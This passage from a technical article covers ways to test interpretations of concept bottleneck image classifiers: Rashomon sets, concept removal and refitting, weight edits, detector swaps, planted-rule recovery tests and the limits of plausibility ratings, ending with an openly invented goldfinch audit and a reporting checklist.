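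The Rashomon set contains every model whose loss L on validation data is within a tolerance ε of a good reference model's:

$$L(\text{model}) \le L(\text{reference}) + \varepsilon$$

If a concept has a large weight in some classifiers in the set and zero weight in others, the data do not show that good predictions require that concept.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, train ten CBMs at once to find such differences. The models share a frozen backbone, but each adds its own small trainable matrices to it and has its own concept layer and linear head. Training reduces the largest class loss and the largest concept loss among the ten, so that no model performs much worse than the others. It also penalizes similarity between their concept predictions.

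Here L is the sum of the class error and the concept error, and the tolerance ε is 0.03, or about 1.5 percentage points for each error. To measure variety, the researchers counted the distinct concepts in the top-ten lists of most influential concepts from all the models within the tolerance. Ten identical lists would give a count of 10. The comparison models are ordinary CBMs retrained from different random starting values.

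| Dataset | Ordinary retraining | Trained to differ |
|---|---|---|
| AwA2 (50 animal species) | 43 | 59 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36 | 61 |
| CUB | 51 | 63 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 36 | 57 |
| CelebA (faces, only six concepts) | 6 | 6 |

The middle column may matter more to most builders than the last one. When models were retrained with new starting values and no attempt to make them differ, 36 to 51 different concepts appeared in the top ten across runs on each of the first four datasets.

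The new method did not buy its variety with lower accuracy on the class pairs for which the paper gives figures:

| Classes | Models | Average similarity of concept predictions | Accuracy on each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigo bunting, blue grosbeak | ordinary retraining | 0.80 | 88.7%, 72.7% |
| | trained to differ | 0.61 | 92.0%, 81.3% |
| Bobcat, leopard | ordinary retraining | 0.85 | 94.2%, 99.6% |
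| | trained to differ | 0.16 | 98.2%, 99.9% |

The models also reacted differently to the same change. For images of tigers, the researchers reversed the signs of five concept scores at a time, chosen from eight that included "orange", "stripes" and "claws". Some models lost no accuracy, while others lost up to 99.5%. A list of the concepts a model needs to recognize a tiger therefore applies only to that trained model.

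These heads are linear but not sparse, and the ten models differ in their scores as well as their weights, so the experiment does not show how many equally good sparse heads exist for one fixed set of scores. Rudin expects the effect to be strongest when outcomes are noisy, as in medicine or criminal justice, and weaker for image labels. But when scores are correlated, many different sparse heads can fit about equally well even if every label is correct.

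A researcher with several good models may be tempted to report only the one with the most convenient explanation. Feng, Zhang and colleagues recommend fixing the selection criteria in advance or reporting all the good models.

### Remove concepts, alone and in groups

A builder with one fixed set of scores can look for a rival model that doesn't use a particular concept by removing that concept and refitting the head. Refitting shows whether the remaining concepts can replace it, whereas setting the concept's score to zero in the existing head shows how much that head depends on the score.

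The two near-duplicates from the earlier bird example, "a yellow belly" (weight 0.48) and "yellow underparts" (weight 0.08), show how much the answers can differ. The table gives the share of the target's variance that the head explains after each change.

| Removed | Score set to zero, weights unchanged | Concept dropped, head refitted |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 35.8% | 35.8% |
| a yellow belly | 8.3% | 33.4% |
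| yellow underparts | 34.5% | 35.8% |
| both | 0% | 0% |

Zeroing the belly score destroys most of the head's predictive power, but after a refit the loss is only 2.4 points, because the underparts concept supplies much of the same information. Zeroing alone therefore makes the belly seem essential, while removing one concept at a time and refitting makes both concepts seem unimportant. Removing both shows that the head has no other source for the information they share.

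Zeroing a concept and refitting without it answer different questions, so readers can't tell which question was answered if the report describes the test only as "we removed the concept." Zeroing is the right test for a claim about the fitted head. To test whether the task needs the concept, the builder has to drop the whole correlated group and refit, choosing λ again by the same rule.

Part of the damage from zeroing also comes from creating an unnatural input, since an average belly score and strongly yellow underparts almost never occur together in real photographs. Refitting without a single concept is uninformative when the vocabulary is very large, as in the ImageNet bottleneck, because the other scores can usually reproduce the missing one. No removal test can distinguish a concept related to the class from a suppressor, so it helps to look at the activation pattern alongside the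 results.

### Intervene on weights, scores and detectors

#### Editing weights

If a reading correctly describes how the head separates two classes, we should be able to use it to correct mistakes. Oikarinen and colleagues looked for misclassified images whose strongest concept scores seemed correct. For each image, they chose a concept that should favor the true class over the predicted class, then raised its weight for the true class by δ and lowered its weight for the predicted class by δ.

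On an image with concept score $s$, this changes the gap between the two class scores by 2δs. If the wrong class leads by Δ and the true class should end up ahead by a margin $m$, the required change is

$$\delta = \frac{\Delta + m}{2s}$$

For a lead of 0.6, a margin of 0.2 and a concept score of 2, δ is 0.2. The researchers usually chose margins between 0.2 and 2.

The researchers' five edits to ten weights corrected 38 predictions and made 17 correct ones wrong. Validation accuracy rose from 71.98% to 72.02% over all 1,000 classes, and by 4.2 points on the 500 images of the ten affected classes. Chance would not easily produce a net gain of 21 images. But these were the five beneficial edits the researchers found in a quick exploration, and they counted the effects on validation images, so the gain on new images could be smaller.

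The edits show that the chosen scores helped separate those pairs of classes on images other than the one that prompted the edit. They don't show that the score for "made of rope or string" responds to rope, because any score that was higher for hampers than for shopping baskets would have worked. The 17 new errors are a reason to test an edit on many images before keeping it.

Overwriting a score tests even less. If correcting a score changes the prediction, then the head used that score on that image, which the weights already showed.

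#### Swapping detectors

A more demanding intervention replaces the part of the model that produces the scores. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) trains five CBMs independently on the same named concepts, then connects each model's concept detector (its backbone and concept layer) to the other models' heads. The heads should be interchangeable if "gray legs" means the same thing in every model, but predictions should get worse if a detector and its head have learned an encoding that the other models don't share.

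The researchers tried this on CUB and on artificial images of colored shapes with ten known concepts and five classes. On the shapes, they also trained with less weight on the concept labels relative to the class labels.

| Data | Weight of concept labels | Accuracy with own head | Accuracy with other heads | Agreement with concept labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 1 | 70.7% | 70.2% | 95.7% |
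| Shapes | 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.5% |
| Shapes | 0.1 | 100.0% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| Shapes | 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

In the last row, the model classifies almost perfectly, but its concept scores agree with the labels only about half the time. The swap reveals this because accuracy with other heads falls to chance level for five classes. On CUB, the swap reduced accuracy by only 0.49 points on average.

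Detectors can disagree about a single concept even when their average performs well. For one CUB photograph of a groove-billed ani, the five detectors gave "gray legs" probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99, and the model misclassified the bird as a shiny cowbird. Comparing the detectors on each concept is therefore worth the small extra effort.

Passing the swap test rules out a private code, but the models can still share a mistake. Five detectors trained on the same photographs can all rely on the same background cue. In the label-free pipeline, the concept layer is trained before the head, and every copy learns from the same CLIP similarities, so these models would probably pass the test even where CLIP is wrong.

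### Test on a rule that is known

None of the checks so far compares a reading with the true rule, because nobody knows that rule for most image classes. A builder can test against a known rule by keeping the real inputs and replacing their labels. The builder chooses a few concepts and their weights, uses them to generate a label for each input, fits the head in the usual way and counts how many of the chosen concepts it recovers.

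Feng, Kothari and colleagues invented an outcome for real hospital notes. Its log-odds rose by 4 if a note mentioned alcohol, fell by 4 if it mentioned smoking, and rose by 5 if it mentioned recreational drugs. They also rose by 4 if the note implied that the patient was unemployed, and by 4 if it implied that the patient was retired. The researchers fitted models with six concepts to between 100 and 800 notes and measured precision, the share of the model's concepts that matched a true one, and recall, the share of true concepts that the model found. If four of the six match four different true concepts, precision is 67% and recall is 80%.

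Their method recovered the concepts better than the alternatives. With 400 notes, it also predicted as well as a model given the five true concepts. These results are encouraging, but the planted effects were very large. An effect of 4 multiplies the odds by about 55, and weaker effects would be harder to find.

The matching rule was also generous. Two concepts matched if their values across the notes had an absolute correlation above 0.5 and the researchers then confirmed by hand that they were closely related. "Waterfowl" and "webbed feet", which correlate at 0.6 in the duck example, would probably pass both tests. The fitted models contained many variants of the smoking concept that were hard to distinguish using the data. A recovery test like this supports reading a concept as "something about smoking", but not as anything more specific.

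A planted rule over a model's own concept scores tests the solver, the penalty and the effect of correlation. It can't test whether the concept names are right, because the builder generates the labels from the same scores. Checking the names requires people to label the concepts in some images. Debole and colleagues used expert labels to evaluate three kinds of CBM that had been trained without them. They gave all three the experts' concept list so that differences in vocabulary could not affect the result. The models often predicted the class correctly from poor concept scores, and class accuracy was not strongly related to concept quality.

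The area under the ROC curve is a better measure of concept scores than ordinary accuracy, which is misleading for rare concepts. If a concept appears in 2% of images, a detector that always reports it absent is right 98% of the time. A few hundred labelled images, with extra examples of rare concepts, are enough to check the handful of concepts a reading depends on.

### Why plausibility ratings are not a substitute

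Asking whether an explanation looks good is much easier. For *CBX-Bench*, three people judged each of 900 pairs of explanations. They saw the image, its true class, the two models' predictions and up to five concepts behind each prediction. They then chose the more useful explanation or called the two equal. All three agreed on only 31% of the pairs. A panel of five multimodal language models, which scored each explanation separately, matched 70.7% of the clear human preferences, compared with 50% expected from random rankings.

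The panel is therefore a reasonable substitute for human preference, but neither the people nor the language models could see how the classifier behaves. Two explanations that show the same five concepts and numbers must get the same rating, even if, in one of the models, contributions that the explanation leaves out outweigh those five. In that case, only the other model's explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what the model computes.

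The instructions to the language models list "concept faithfulness" as a criterion but define it as whether the weights reflect plausible importance. This definition can reward an error, such as the earlier score that detects cardinals but is named "a black mask on the face". *CBX-Bench* presents its rankings as comparisons between displayed explanations, not as proof of faithfulness. The rankings are useful for finding concept lists that people would reject as irrelevant or repetitive.

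### An invented audit of one class

This example and its numbers are invented. A label-free model with 300 concepts recognizes bird species using ten concepts per class on average. Its largest weight for "American goldfinch" is 0.62, on "a yellow belly". Someone wants to report that the model recognizes goldfinches mainly by their yellow bellies. The model correctly identifies 52 of 60 goldfinches in the test images.

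| Check | Result | What it does to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 100 half-samples | belly selected in 64, underparts in 58, at least one of them in all 100; "black wings" in 97 | "Belly" is too specific, and the wings belong in the claim |
| Three new concept lists | a concept for yellow plumage has the largest weight each time; a wing concept appears twice | The finding about yellow does not depend on one wording |
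| Belly score set to zero | 31 of 60 correct | This head relies heavily on the score |
| Belly concept dropped, head refitted | 51 of 60 correct | Other concepts can replace it |
| All three yellow concepts dropped, head refitted | 36 of 60 correct | The rest of the vocabulary replaces yellow only partly |
| Detectors swapped among five training runs | average loss of 1 point | No sign of a private code |
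| 300 images labelled by people | area under the ROC curve of 0.94 for "yellow belly", but 0.61 among birds with yellow somewhere on the body | The score mostly detects yellow, wherever it is |

The original claim fails, mainly because of the last row. This version fits the evidence: "This model favors goldfinch over most other species when its scores for yellow plumage are high. It also uses a score named 'black wings', which we have not checked against labels." Nothing in the audit suggests that the position of the yellow matters to the model.

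### What to report

Anyone who publishes a reading of the weights should give enough detail for others to repeat the checks:

- the exact claim, with the class or classes that serve as the comparison
- the backbone, and whether it was trained on the same classes
- the source of the concepts and scores, the size of the vocabulary and the scaling
- the penalty, the rule for choosing λ, any refit, and the resulting NEC or NCC
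- test accuracy for this head, a dense head and a random-concept control at the same sparsity
- the weight beside its activation-pattern value, and the total contribution of concepts that the chart omits
- the share of refits that selected the concept, and the share that selected any member of its correlated group
- the number of other vocabularies and training runs examined, including those that disagreed
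- for each removal test, which concepts were removed together and whether the head was refitted
- the number of images on which people checked the concept, how they were chosen, and the result
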